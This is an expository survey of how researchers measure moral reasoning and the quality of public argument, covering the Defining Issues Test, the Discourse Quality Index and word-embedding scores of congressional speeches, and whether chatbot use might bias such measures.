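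If people mostly ask a chatbot whether a website is reliable, their only remaining judgment is whether to believe its reply. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, someone who believes everything it says will also be right 95% of the time, and a careful checker can hardly do better. A useful test therefore needs a much larger share of wrong replies than people normally see, but also enough correct ones that people who distrust every reply don't score well. The discernment and distrust formulas used for headlines also work here. However, people who notice that half the replies are wrong may become more careful than they would be at home, so the test could overstate how well they judge a chatbot they use every day.

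A live chatbot would also give different replies in each round, so researchers couldn't tell whether the people or the chatbot had changed. They would have to store a fixed set of replies, which would look dated after a few years. ICILS already uses a workable compromise. It mixes old questions with new ones and accepts the resulting linking error.

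## Tests of moral reasoning

People who know the facts of a public question still have to decide what would be fair. Psychologists use tests of moral reasoning to study how people make such decisions. The best known is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which first appeared in 1974 and had been taken by about half a million people by 1999. American students' scores seem to have fallen between about 1980 and 2006, but the evidence comes from whoever happened to take the test, and no comparable series covers the years since chatbots arrived.

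### Stages and dilemmas

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg presented people with moral dilemmas, asked them to explain their choices, and sorted the explanations into six stages. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) summarizes the stages in three pairs. At the preconventional stages, 1 and 2, people try to avoid punishment or serve their own interests. At the conventional stages, 3 and 4, they meet other people's expectations or follow rules. At the postconventional stages, 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles that apply to everyone. Stage 4 is the most common among adults, and Stage 6 is rare.

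Scoring interviews takes a lot of work, so James Rest at the University of Minnesota developed a multiple-choice alternative, the DIT. The original version, DIT-1, has six dilemmas, and DIT-2, from the late 1990s, has five. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) prints one of them in full. In it, Mustaq Singh, whose family is starving, considers stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it to sell at a huge profit. People first say whether he should take the food, but this choice doesn't count towards the main score. They then read 12 short questions that someone might consider in deciding, rate the importance of each from 1 to 5, and rank the four most important.

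Most of the questions fall into three groups. Personal interest questions are about the people involved, such as whether a loving father would naturally steal for his family. Maintaining norms questions are about law and order, such as whether people should uphold the community's laws. Postconventional questions are about the principles behind the rules, such as what values social cooperation should be based on.

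A few questions sound impressive but mean nothing, such as "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Researchers discard the answers of anyone who ranks too many of these highly.

### From rankings to a score

The traditional score, called the P score, uses only the rankings. A postconventional question earns 4 points if a person ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Other questions earn nothing. Suppose someone ranks the questions about Mustaq Singh like this (the grouping follows their wording):

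| Rank | Question | Group | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are laws getting in the way of people's most basic claims? | Postconventional | 4 |
| 2 | Should the community's laws be upheld? | Maintaining norms | 0 |
| 3 | Would stealing do more good overall? | Postconventional | 2 |
| 4 | Isn't it natural for a loving father to steal for his family? | Personal interest | 0 |

She earns 6 of the 10 possible points. If she earns 2, 4, 3 and 5 on the other four dilemmas, her total is 20 out of 50. The P score is the total as a percentage:

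P = 100 × postconventional points / (10 × number of dilemmas) = 100 × 20/50 = 40

In a sample of 200 students, Rest and colleagues found average P scores of 23 for ninth-graders, 29 for new college students, 34 for college seniors, and 54 for graduate and professional students. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) reports that three or four of the 12 questions in each dilemma are postconventional. Someone who ranked the questions in DIT-1 at random would therefore average about 29, the same as the new college students.

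The P score ignores the ratings. Two people can both score 40 even if one thinks the personal interest questions matter a great deal and the other dismisses them. A newer index, N2, gives the second person a higher score. It adds to the P score a measure of how much more important the person rated the postconventional questions than the personal interest ones, relative to the spread of their ratings. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, chose N2 after trying dozens of alternatives. In one comparison, the average gain among 502 students in ethics education programmes was 13.9 times its standard error on N2 and 11.2 times on P.

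Both indices assume that the stages form a single scale. *Stages of moral judgment development* tested this by applying item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, to 55,319 cases. The order of the stages in people's answers fitted Kohlberg's theory well, as expected if the DIT measures a single dimension. That is a good reason to sum up someone's answers in one number, but it doesn't prove that a higher number means better reasoning, because a scale from traditional to liberal views could also produce this order. The study also found that the same stage was harder in some stories than in others, so replacing the stories can change the scores.

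The DIT can detect large changes in groups of students. *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* (Bebeau, 2008) describes 1,207 dental students at the University of Minnesota who took the test at the start and end of their course. The share with a clear preference for postconventional questions rose from 42% to 59%. After the school cut back its ethics teaching, later classes finished with scores like those of entering students. Moral reasoning as the DIT measures it therefore seems to depend partly on training.

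Detecting the effect of AI on a whole population would be much harder. P scores have a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, so the fall of 0.04 standard deviations in the running example would be 0.6 points. With two random samples of 1,000 people, the minimum detectable change is 1.9 points.

### Have scores fallen?

The widespread belief that morality is declining is poor evidence that it is. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert studied this belief in *The Illusion of Moral Decline*, which Mastroianni summarizes in his newsletter, Experimental History. In surveys from 2002 and 2006, a majority in every country covered said that moral decline was at least a moderately big problem. Across the surveys they examined, people were as likely to perceive a decline as people had been a generation earlier, and they reported more decline over 50 years than over one. People would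 give these answers if morals were steadily getting worse, but also if they always believed that the past was better.

Bebeau's research on moral decline also began with an impression, which she formed while teaching ethics to dental students. In some years, up to 30% of the class complained that she was imposing her values on them. Entering students' DIT scores also seemed to be falling, even though their college grades were better than those of earlier classes. She and Stephen Thoma, another of the DIT's developers, reviewed decades of results in a 2008 conference paper, *Moral Judgment Competency Is Declining over Time*.

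According to Bebeau's account of the paper, scores fell among both college and graduate students across the samples that the DIT's developers used to set norms in 1979, 1989, 1998 and 2003. To check whether this only reflected changes in who took the test, she and Thoma looked separately at college students at a Southern university, tested in seven of the years between 1989 and 2006, and entering dental students at a Midwestern university, tested every year from 1998 to 2006. Scores fell in both groups, and personal interest reasoning increased.

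The norm samples are weak evidence of a decline. Bebeau notes that the samples from 1989 on are based on a broader definition of graduate education, which alone could lower the graduate average. She also cites a study of 7,642 people in which the institution someone attended helped predict their score, so the average depends on which institutions took part. Wider college entry could also have lowered the average. If a fifth of the students in a later sample would not have gone to college in 1979, and they scored 10 points lower than the rest, the average would be 2 points lower even if no one's reasoning had got worse.

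Tracking a single university removes differences between institutions, but the kind of student who enrols there can still change. Wider admission might explain part of the fall at the Southern university, but it can hardly explain the fall among dental students, because dentistry had become harder to get into, with ten applicants for every place at Minnesota. But dentists' average income had more than doubled since 1990, so the profession may have begun to attract more people who cared about money. This would fit the rise in personal interest reasoning even if young people in general hadn't changed.

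The switch from DIT-1 to DIT-2 is another possible explanation, since any results from before the late 1990s must come from DIT-1. When Rest and colleagues gave both versions to the same people, the scores correlated at 0.79, about as high as their reliability allows. But the correlation would be just as high if everyone scored five points lower on one version. Even after Rest and colleagues set the two scales to the same overall average, college seniors averaged 34 with the old test and index and 40 with the new ones, while ninth-graders averaged 23 with the old and about 21 with the new.

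The new version also came with looser checks for careless answers. The old checks excluded 58% of the ninth-graders and the new ones only 11%. Keeping more low scorers would reduce the average of a mixed sample. These changes make comparisons across the late 1990s unreliable, unless researchers rescored the old answers by the new rules. The changes matter less for the dental students if the school used the same version throughout.

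The political meaning of the questions may have changed too. One dilemma in DIT-1 concerns students protesting the Vietnam War, which was recent in 1979 but history to anyone starting college in 2003. A general shift towards conservative views could also lower scores. However, that shift would probably appear mainly as more concern for law and order, whereas the change that troubled Bebeau most was the growth of personal interest reasoning.

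Less careful answering fits that pattern better. Someone who ranks questions at random will pick more of the personal interest ones than a thoughtful person will. If another 5% of a group averaging 54, like the graduate and professional students above, began answering at random and got past the checks, the group's average would fall by about 1.25 points, twice the fall in the running example.

A real decline among American students before 2006 is plausible, because scores fell in two separate series and wider college entry can't easily explain both. But Bebeau gives no significance tests for these declines, and the classes were small. With about 80 dental students a year over nine years, a steady fall would have to total at least about 5 points to be reliably detectable. The test was also not given to a representative sample of young Americans, so the results are weak evidence about the rest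 of the population.

*Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) gives new norms based on 73,740 people who took DIT-2 between 2011 and 2020. It breaks the scores down by education, gender and age, but not by year, so the norms can't show a trend. Comparing them with older norms would raise the same problems of who took the test and which version they took.

The database behind the new norms could be more useful than the norms. It holds about 7,400 results per year. If each year's results were a random sample, the minimum detectable change between two years would be about 0.7 points, and a comparison would have about a two in three chance of detecting the 0.6-point fall in the running example. But researchers order the test for whichever group they are studying, so changes in who takes it could easily shift the average by more than that. Following institutions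 that use the test every year would reduce this problem. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so they could serve as a baseline.

Dolan (2019), in *New study finds journalists score far lower in moral reasoning*, also reports a decline: 171 American journalists scored lower on the DIT than a group who had taken it 13 years earlier, though still above average. The researchers tested whether reminding journalists of their profession would raise their scores, and it didn't. Patrick Ferrucci, who led the study, suggests that news organizations now do less to pass on professional ethics.

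Ferrucci also points out that everyone in the new sample identified as a digital journalist, so the two groups may have differed in much more than the year they took the test. If the earlier group was about the same size, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more. If journalists' scores did fall, the cause might be a change in who enters the profession, a change in the profession itself or, as Ferrucci says, a decline across society.

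### Recognizing a good reason

Choosing a good reason from a list is easier than thinking of one. Someone might rank the question about the basis for social cooperation first but be unable to explain what it has to do with stealing food. Critics therefore see interviews as a better way to study moral reasoning.

Rest and colleagues reply that people have little insight into how they reach moral judgments. A three-year-old can speak grammatically without being able to state any rules of grammar, and people may likewise understand moral principles they can't put into words. Interview results have also matched the researchers' own views suspiciously well. Kohlberg's interviewees talked like the philosopher John Rawls, whom Kohlberg admired, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan talked like feminists. Rest and colleagues add that DIT scores correlate above 0.6 with tests of how well people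 understand moral arguments, so high scorers aren't just picking phrases that sound good.

This is a good defense of the DIT as a measure of how people judge, but self-government also requires citizens to produce reasons. If people got used to asking a chatbot for arguments and picking the one they found most convincing, they would be practicing what the DIT measures. Their ability to come up with arguments could decline while their scores stayed the same.

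### Moral development or political liberalism?

People with liberal views tend to score higher on the DIT. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* puts the typical correlation with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65. In 1983 the psychologist Nicholas Emler and two colleagues argued that differences in moral reasoning between adults are really differences in political ideology. If they are right, a fall in a country's average score could simply mean that the country has become more conservative.

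To test this, Rest and colleagues used DIT-2 scores, religious fundamentalism and self-reported conservatism to predict people's views on issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of suspects. All three helped to predict the views, and the DIT score had the largest standardized weight, at 0.48, compared with −0.23 for conservatism and −0.14 for fundamentalism. The DIT also doesn't give P points for every left-wing answer. Questions that express hostility to the establishment count towards a separate score instead.

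These results show that the DIT measures something other than whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, but not that it measures moral ability, because the views it predicted were about civil liberties. Someone can hold liberal views on such issues without choosing the label, and a five-point scale of conservatism would miss much of that. Researchers who use the DIT to track a population should record political views in every round and check whether people with similar views are also scoring lower.

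A related objection is that the theory behind the test favours one kind of morality. The National Association of Scholars' *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?* argues that the theory in effect ranks Kant and Mill as more mature than Hume, Aristotle or Hegel, and philosophers as more mature than fundamentalist ministers. Gilligan argued that it undervalues caring for particular people, a moral outlook she associated with women.

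The evidence doesn't support the concern that the test is biased against women, since Gungordu and colleagues found that women scored higher than men at every level of education. Rest and colleagues answer the broader objection by claiming less. They no longer tie the highest stage to a single philosopher, and they say the DIT is about laws and institutions, not about being a good friend or parent. That focus makes the test more suitable for measuring civic capacity. But someone who has thought hard about a dilemma and concluded that upholding the law matters most still earns no points for it. So a lower average is better described as less weight given to certain public principles than as a loss of moral ability.

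Some researchers avoid ranking moral outlooks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which studies how language models influence people's moral judgments, uses 20 dilemmas about causing harm. The harm would bring about the best overall outcome in ten of them but not in the other ten. Comparing a person's answers across the two sets gives separate estimates of how strongly they reject harm as such and how much they care about outcomes. This method, called process dissociation, could show that a population's moral judgments are changing, but because it doesn't treat a change in either direction as a decline, it couldn't show whether people were getting worse at moral reasoning.

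### Taking the test with a chatbot

A chatbot can immediately rank the questions in a DIT dilemma by importance, while a search engine is little help because respondents can't look up which question should matter most. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports that ChatGPT took a short version of the test in May 2023 and gave answers roughly comparable to those of undergraduates. It explained them with postconventional ideas such as a moral duty to preserve life. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) extends such testing to several languages. Chatbots' answers and explanations don't show that they reason morally, but a respondent who wants to finish a 40-minute questionnaire quickly only needs plausible answers.

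The DIT's checks flag random answers, missing answers, a fondness for nonsense questions and a failure to distinguish between questions. They weren't designed to detect answers copied from a chatbot, and a capable chatbot would probably make none of these mistakes. Researchers could therefore discard the answers of a bored student who did the test alone and keep those of a student who copied everything.

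How much this affects the average depends on the chatbot's score. A chatbot that answers like an undergraduate would hardly change an undergraduate group's average. Suppose instead that unaided students average 35 and the chatbot scores 55, about the level of a graduate student. If 10% of students used it, the observed average would be 37. If only about 3% used it, that would be enough to hide the 0.6-point fall in the running example.

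The evidence that online and supervised versions of the test give similar results predates ChatGPT. Choi, Han and colleagues gave the short version to 245 students online and 108 in a lab, and found no significant difference in scores (*Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*). With groups this size, they could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, which is eight times the fall in the running example. The same comparison today would also have to account for chatbot use in the online group.

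The simplest safeguard is to give the test on paper in a supervised room. The Online Ethics Center's *Defining Issues Test (DIT and DIT-2)* lists both paper and online versions. Researchers could randomly assign some students at the same university to each version to get an unaided score and estimate how much outside help is changing the online results.

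## Hand-coding the quality of political debate

Speakers in a debate have to come up with their own reasons and answer other people's, unlike people taking the Defining Issues Test. Legislatures publish transcripts of their debates, so researchers can score them without testing anyone, including debates from long before chatbots. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the best-known method, the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). But hardly anyone has followed one legislature for decades, and politicians' scores are a poor guide to what the public can do.

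### The coding scheme

The DQI is based on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his account, a rule is valid only if everyone it may affect accepts its consequences, and people find out whether they can accept them by giving and criticizing reasons. Steenbergen and colleagues turned his conditions for such an exchange into seven categories. Habermas also requires speakers to be sincere, but the index leaves this out because coders can't observe what a speaker really thinks.

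Coders score each speech separately, and an interruption counts as a speech. They code only the parts that make a demand, which means a proposal about what should or shouldn't be done. Suppose a city council is debating a cap on rents, and one member gives this invented speech:

> We should cap rents. Landlords couldn't raise them faster than wages, so poorer families wouldn't have to leave when their leases end. Those families have held our neighbourhoods together for years. My opponent warns that a cap will discourage building. That is a serious concern, so I propose exempting new homes.

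| Category | Codes | This speech |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech short; 1: neither happens | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a clear link to the demand; 2: one complete link; 3: two or more | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0: group interests; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: helping the worst off | 0 and 2b |
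| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: only negative remarks; 1: no explicit remarks either way; 2: at least one positive remark | 2 |
| Respect for other people's demands | Same codes as for groups | Not coded |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs in another debate; 2: offers one that fits this debate | 2 |

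The speaker gives one reason, which is complete because the speaker explains how a cap would let families stay. A coder might treat the exemption as a second demand with its own implied reason and raise the level of justification to 3. The mention of poorer families gets two codes, since they are both a particular group and among the worst off. Respect for demands isn't coded because the only demand on the agenda is the cap, which the speaker supports.

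### How far coders agree

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. Two of them independently coded its 56 relevant speeches, making nine judgments about each, and agreed on 461 of the 504 judgments (91.5%). This figure is somewhat inflated because every speech got the same code on three of the nine judgments. For instance, nobody complained about an interruption or offered a compromise. Without those three, agreement was 87%.

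Coders can also agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The coders gave the same rating for level of justification to 73.2% of speeches. The published kappa is 0.615, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. It implies that the coders would have agreed on about 30.4% of speeches by chance alone, since (0.732 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304) = 0.615.

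For respect towards counterarguments, the coders agreed on 89% of speeches, but kappa was only 0.56. Most of the agreement was on speeches where the speaker had no counterargument to answer. In ten speeches, at least one coder saw a counterargument, and the coders gave the same code in only four of those. Ten speeches are too few to settle much, but this result most needs repeating because answering objections is central to deliberation.

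*Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) reports that kappas for the level of justification ranged from 0.62 to 0.97 in later work. This is good agreement for a task that takes so much judgment. It shows that trained people can apply the codes consistently within one project, but not that a different team would apply them the same way 20 years later.

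### Where debate scores well

The index's creators applied it to legislatures in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Britain. *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005) summarizes the results. Debates scored better in systems where parties share power, in presidential systems, in second chambers, behind closed doors, and on issues that didn't polarize the parties. The differences were mainly in how much respect speakers showed.

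*Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians* (Bächtiger and Beste, 2017) reports that politicians justify their positions more fully in public but show more respect in private. This may be because they argue for the benefit of voters in public and need to reach an agreement in private. If a legislature began televising its committees, respect could therefore fall and justification rise without any change in its members' abilities.

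Lord and Tamvaki adapted the index for the European Parliament in *The Politics of Justification?* (2011). They coded 32 debates, mostly from 2004 to 2009, with 884 speakers. Their version records whether a speaker appeals to interests, values or rights, and whether the common good in question is national, European or global. It also records whether speakers give or demand an account of what they or others have said and done.

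About 58% of the speeches gave at least one complete justification, and half appealed to a European common good, compared with 15% to a national one. About 16% showed disrespect for other speakers, and 25% for their arguments or actions. Among members of the smaller party groups, which were less often part of a majority, 57% scored low on respect, compared with 27% in the three large groups. Lord and Tamvaki conclude that debate in the parliament was about as good as in national parliaments. But they chose debates to test theories about what affects quality, so the averages don't describe the parliament's debates as a whole.

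### Citizens compared with legislators

In May 2009, 348 randomly selected Europeans met in Brussels for EuroPolis, a three-day deliberative poll in which small groups discussed migration and climate change. Researchers coded the migration discussions in 13 of the 25 groups. Bächtiger and Lindell compare the results with those from the four national legislatures and a Swiss committee debate on language policy, which they chose as an example of good practice.

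| | EuroPolis citizens | Four legislatures | Swiss committee debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches coded | 943 | 4,805 | 158 |
| No justification, or an incomplete one | 58% | 33% | 23% |
| Two or more complete justifications | 10% | 39% | 53% |
| Appeal to the common good | 16% | 15% | 22% |
| Disrespectful | 4% | 24% | 9% |
| Explicitly respectful | 16% | 12% | 26% |

Citizens gave weaker justifications than legislators but were far less often disrespectful. (The published respect figures for the legislatures add up to 107%, so at least one is wrong. Even if the whole error were in the share of disrespectful speeches, that share would still be about 17%.)

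The two groups worked under very different conditions. Legislators have staff, prepared speeches, years of practice and opponents to beat at the next election. The citizens had briefing material, experts to question and a facilitator to keep the discussion on track. The legislative debates also dated from the late 1980s and the 1990s and covered other subjects, including abortion. Ordinary people can evidently discuss migration politely when the discussion is well run, but these figures don't show that they are naturally more respectful than politicians, or worse at reasoning.

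The table counts speeches, which may be unfair to people in a conversation, because they don't repeat their reasons every time they speak. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, counted a participant as meeting a standard if they met it at least once. They also added two categories, asking questions and telling personal stories. By this measure, an average participant had a 37% chance of giving a sophisticated justification, and 10% of participants met all six standards. About 28% both gave a sophisticated justification and showed respect for other people's arguments.

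This method rates citizens more favorably, but it favors people who speak more often. Participants spoke about six times each. Someone with a 10% chance of giving a sophisticated justification in each speech would have a 47% chance of giving at least one in six speeches, but only a 27% chance in three. If a later event had larger groups, its participants would speak less often and appear less able.

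Gerber and colleagues also found that working-class participants scored lower. Those from Central and Eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications. The lower scores may reflect a real disadvantage in such discussions, or they may mean that the codes favour an educated way of speaking. Gerber and colleagues draw no conclusions about how well these participants reasoned in private. Any comparison over time would have to allow for changes in the social mix of participants.

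### Following one legislature for decades

There is little evidence on trends, and Bächtiger and Lindell call for comparable data over time. The closest study to a long series, Wyss, Beste and Bächtiger's *A Decline in the Quality of Debate?*, covers immigration debates in the Swiss parliament from 1968 to 2014. Instead of the DQI, it uses cognitive complexity, a psychological measure of how complex a speaker's reasoning is. Complexity fell over the period, but the rise of the Swiss People's Party drove the decline, and the party's simpler style hardly spread to others. The upper chamber scored higher than the lower one throughout.

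So the average fell mainly because the mix of speakers changed. The fall still matters because the debates were simpler, but it isn't evidence that the other politicians had lost any ability, let alone that Swiss citizens had.

Repeating the DQI in this way would take a lot of coding. With 1,000 speeches from each period, the smallest detectable change in a 24% share of disrespectful speeches is about 5 percentage points. Detecting a fall of 0.04 standard deviations in an overall score, as in the running example of heavy AI use, would take 9,800 speeches per period, about twice as many as the original project coded in all four countries. Speeches from the same debate tend to resemble one another, which would increase both the smallest detectable change and the number of speeches needed.

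The mix of speeches can also shift the average. In the 1998 Commons debate, the main speakers averaged 5.5 on a version of the index that runs from 0 to 6, and everyone else averaged 2.9. People who intervene briefly have little time to give two complete reasons. Main speeches made up about 41% of all speeches. New rules on interventions could suddenly cut that share to 31%, which would lower the average by 0.25 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, nearly four times the fall in the running example.

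Coders' standards can also drift. If a new team marked as disrespectful every speech the old team would have, plus 5% of the rest, the share marked disrespectful would rise from 24% to nearly 28%. This could happen even if coders within each team agreed closely. It would be better for one team to code speeches from every period in random order, with the dates removed.

Coders also have to decide which period's standards to apply. A remark about single mothers that sounded neutral in 1968 may sound contemptuous to a coder today. Formal manners change too. Steenbergen and colleagues left politeness towards other speakers out of the index, partly because a chamber's code of conduct may dictate it. Coding every period by present-day standards gives a consistent series, but it would describe how old debates look now and might miss how respectful they seemed to participants.

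### Good form and bad reasons

The DQI measures whether a speaker links a reason to a demand, not whether the reason is true or the link is convincing, so the invented council member would get the same score even if rent caps drove poorer families out. Bächtiger and colleagues reply that, for Habermas, only the participants can judge what counts as a good reason, so an outside coder should judge only the form of an argument. They admit that a clever speaker can hide a weak argument behind elaborate ones. In their view, a complete argument is necessary for good reasoning but doesn't guarantee it, so low scores are more trustworthy than high ones.

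This is a reasonable defense, though low scores can mislead too. People often leave out steps that their listeners can fill in, as Bächtiger and colleagues acknowledge. The coding rules allow for this by accepting an implied link if everyone in the debate would clearly understand it. A coder may find it hard to judge what participants would have understood in a debate from 50 years ago.

Adding the categories into one score causes more trouble. Steenbergen and colleagues found that level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect for groups rose and fell together in the Commons debate, so they added those three scores. The council member would get 2 for justification, 1 for appealing to the common good and 2 for respect for groups, a total of 5 out of 6. But respect for other people's demands tended to be lower when the other categories were higher, although only nine speeches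 had codes for all five categories.

Lord and Tamvaki report a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items varies together, of only 0.47 for the categories in the European Parliament. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 before adding items up, so Lord and Tamvaki combined only the respect categories and analysed the others separately. *Deliberation in parliaments*, a review of this research, reports that across the original legislatures only the respect categories varied together as expected. It adds that a debate with high respect and no compromise can get the same total as one with moderate amounts of both. Steenbergen and colleagues never required every category to fit in every debate, but anyone tracking a trend should report each category separately, because a fall in respect could cancel out a rise in justification in a combined score.

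### Speaking for an audience

Politicians in a public debate rarely try to persuade each other. They often defend decisions their parties have already made, and they want to convince the people watching from outside. *Deliberation in parliaments* argues that the DQI can therefore give high scores to hypocrites who justify a fixed position by appealing to the common good.

Bächtiger and colleagues concede that sincerity is very hard to measure. They cite Habermas's example of courts, where lawyers argue strategically but the procedure makes their arguments count anyway. Bächtiger and Beste argue that representatives shouldn't always behave like ideal deliberators. In public, their job includes giving voters robust reasons for competing policies, and respect matters more when they negotiate in private. If that is right, a low score for respect in a televised debate may reflect politicians making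 their case to voters, and the index works best for comparing debates of the same kind. Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek, who calls the index "just a comparative measure" that can't show whether a debate is good enough.

A legislature's score is weak evidence about the public. Its members aren't a random sample of citizens, and cameras, party discipline and speaking rules affect their scores. The score describes the quality of argument that citizens hear from their representatives. A drop would matter even if citizens' own abilities stayed the same, because they would have fewer complete reasons to judge.

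Conversely, scores for prepared speeches could rise while both politicians and voters got worse at arguing unaided. Politicians have long used speechwriters, and a chatbot can now write two complete justifications and a courteous answer to the other side within seconds. Unscripted exchanges, such as interruptions and the replies to them, would be better evidence of unaided ability. They are short and tend to score low, so researchers would have to compare them only with earlier exchanges of the same kind. Transcripts from before chatbots already exist, so researchers can still code them as a baseline, by hand or by machine.

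## Automated measures of argument in public text

Coding a single debate by hand can take several weeks (Bosley 2024, *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*), so hand-coded studies rarely go beyond a few thousand speeches, while computers can score millions. Researchers have tried three automated methods: counting words, training a classifier on hand-coded examples, and giving a language model the codebook. In the best-known result, a measure of evidence-based language in the US Congress has fallen since the mid-1970s. Showing that the scores reflect reasoning is now a bigger problem than small samples, and some politicians now read out speeches drafted by AI.

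### Counting words

The oldest methods need only a text and a formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A speech with 24 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores grade 11.5 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. If the parliamentary reporter had split every sentence in half with a full stop, the same words would score grade 6.8. The grade can therefore fall because politicians use shorter sentences or transcribers punctuate differently, even if the quality of reasoning hasn't declined.

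Other measures count types of words. *Comparing the language style of heads of state* describes one that measures analytical thinking. Logical, analytical thinkers tend to use more articles and prepositions, while people who think in stories use more pronouns, adverbs and auxiliary verbs. Earlier studies found that analytical language has declined among American political leaders, but a person can argue well in either style.

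Integrative complexity is closer to deliberation. Psychologists score a passage from 1 to 7 for whether the speaker recognizes more than one side of a question and connects them. Simply stating that rent caps help tenants scores 1. A speaker who also accepts that caps may discourage building scores about 3, and one who explains how to trade the two off scores 5 or more. Trained people usually do the scoring by hand. A program that looks for words such as "however" will miss a trade-off stated without them, and will give credit to a speaker who says "however" and then dismisses the other side. In a related finding, the complexity of Swiss immigration debates fell, and the decline came mostly from one party.

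Researchers can repeat word counts as often as they like, which is the method's main advantage. Külz, Spitz and colleagues (2023), in *United States politicians' tone became more negative with 2016 primary campaigns*, analysed 24 million quotes from 18,627 politicians in online news between 2008 and 2020. They could link the change in tone to the 2016 primaries, which they couldn't have done with a test held every six years. But journalists choose which quotes to print, so some of the change may have come from their choices rather than from how politicians spoke.

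### Evidence and intuition in Congress

In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) scored 8.4 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They began with 49 words associated with evidence, such as "fact", "proof" and "statistics", and 35 associated with intuition, such as "believe", "guess" and "common sense". Counting only these words would miss a speaker who said "figures" instead of "statistics", so they used word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) learned from the words that tend to appear near it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

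The program averages the embeddings of the evidence words, of the intuition words and of the words in a speech. It then measures how similar the speech's average is to each of the other two, adjusts for length, and expresses both similarities in standard deviations from the mean (z):

score = z(similarity to evidence words) − z(similarity to intuition words)

The average score peaked at 0.36 in the two-year session of 1975–76. It then fell by about 0.03 per session in nearly a straight line, and recently reached its lowest level since 1879. Both parties' scores fell, reaching medians of −0.44 for Democrats and −0.75 for Republicans in 2021–22.

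In sessions when the score was high, the parties tended to be less polarized (a correlation of −0.62) and Congress tended to pass more laws (0.80). The score's correlation with the top 1%'s share of income two years later was −0.95. This is weaker evidence of a link than its size suggests, because each series has mostly made one gradual reversal since the 1940s, which leaves few independent observations to compare. Aroyehun and colleagues say that these associations don't establish causes.

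To check the score, they had 156 people rate how evidence-based and how intuition-based each of 592 excerpts was. Given one excerpt that the raters considered evidence-based and one that they considered intuition-based, the score ranks the two correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure ranged from 60% to 94% across decades, with about 40 excerpts per decade.

The score picks up something that people recognize, but it isn't the quality of an argument. In examples from the study's 2024 preprint, a senator who asked colleagues to repeat the form in which they had tabulated a comparison got a positive score, and a eulogy for a former congressman got a negative one, though neither argued for anything. The intuition list also includes "dishonest", "propaganda" and "phony", so members who accuse each other of lying will tend to lower the score even when they have proof.

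Politicians may also have come to care more about seeming sincere than about being accurate. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* links the decline to populism, in which speakers prove their honesty by seeming sincere. Live television coverage, which began in the House in 1979 and in the Senate in 1986, may have encouraged this. It came too late to have started the decline but early enough to have prolonged it. In either case, members could be as capable of weighing evidence as their predecessors but have less reason to do it in public.

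Sampling error hardly matters because every speech is included, so sensitivity is limited by how much the average varies around its trend. The published figures imply that sessions typically deviate from the straight line by about 0.06 points, so a new influence would have to lower a single session by about 0.2 points to stand out reliably. In the running example of heavy AI use, the fall of 0.04 standard deviations would be only about 0.05 points, which is how much the congressional average already falls every three or four years.

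### Could a changing vocabulary explain the fall?

Suppose members of Congress cited evidence as often in 2020 as in 1975, but said "the numbers are clear" where their predecessors said "the statistics demonstrate". The score could fall even though their reasoning hadn't changed.

Aroyehun and colleagues tested two versions of this worry. They gave every topic equal weight in every session to check whether Congress had moved on to subjects that involve less evidence, and the trend looked much the same. They also trained separate embeddings on each two-decade slice of speeches to check whether the keywords had changed meaning. The meanings were fairly stable, and the trend again looked similar.

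These checks make the decline more credible, but neither they nor the human ratings rule out a general shift towards informal speech. The ratings show that the score can rank excerpts from the same decade, but not that a score of zero means the same thing in 1975 as in 2020. Researchers could test for this consistency, called measurement invariance, by taking excerpts from both periods that raters consider equally evidence-based and checking whether the recent ones score lower. With the existing 40 or so excerpts per decade, the test could reliably detect only a drift of more than 0.6 standard deviations, about as large as the whole decline. Detecting a drift a quarter of that size would take about 700 excerpts from each period.

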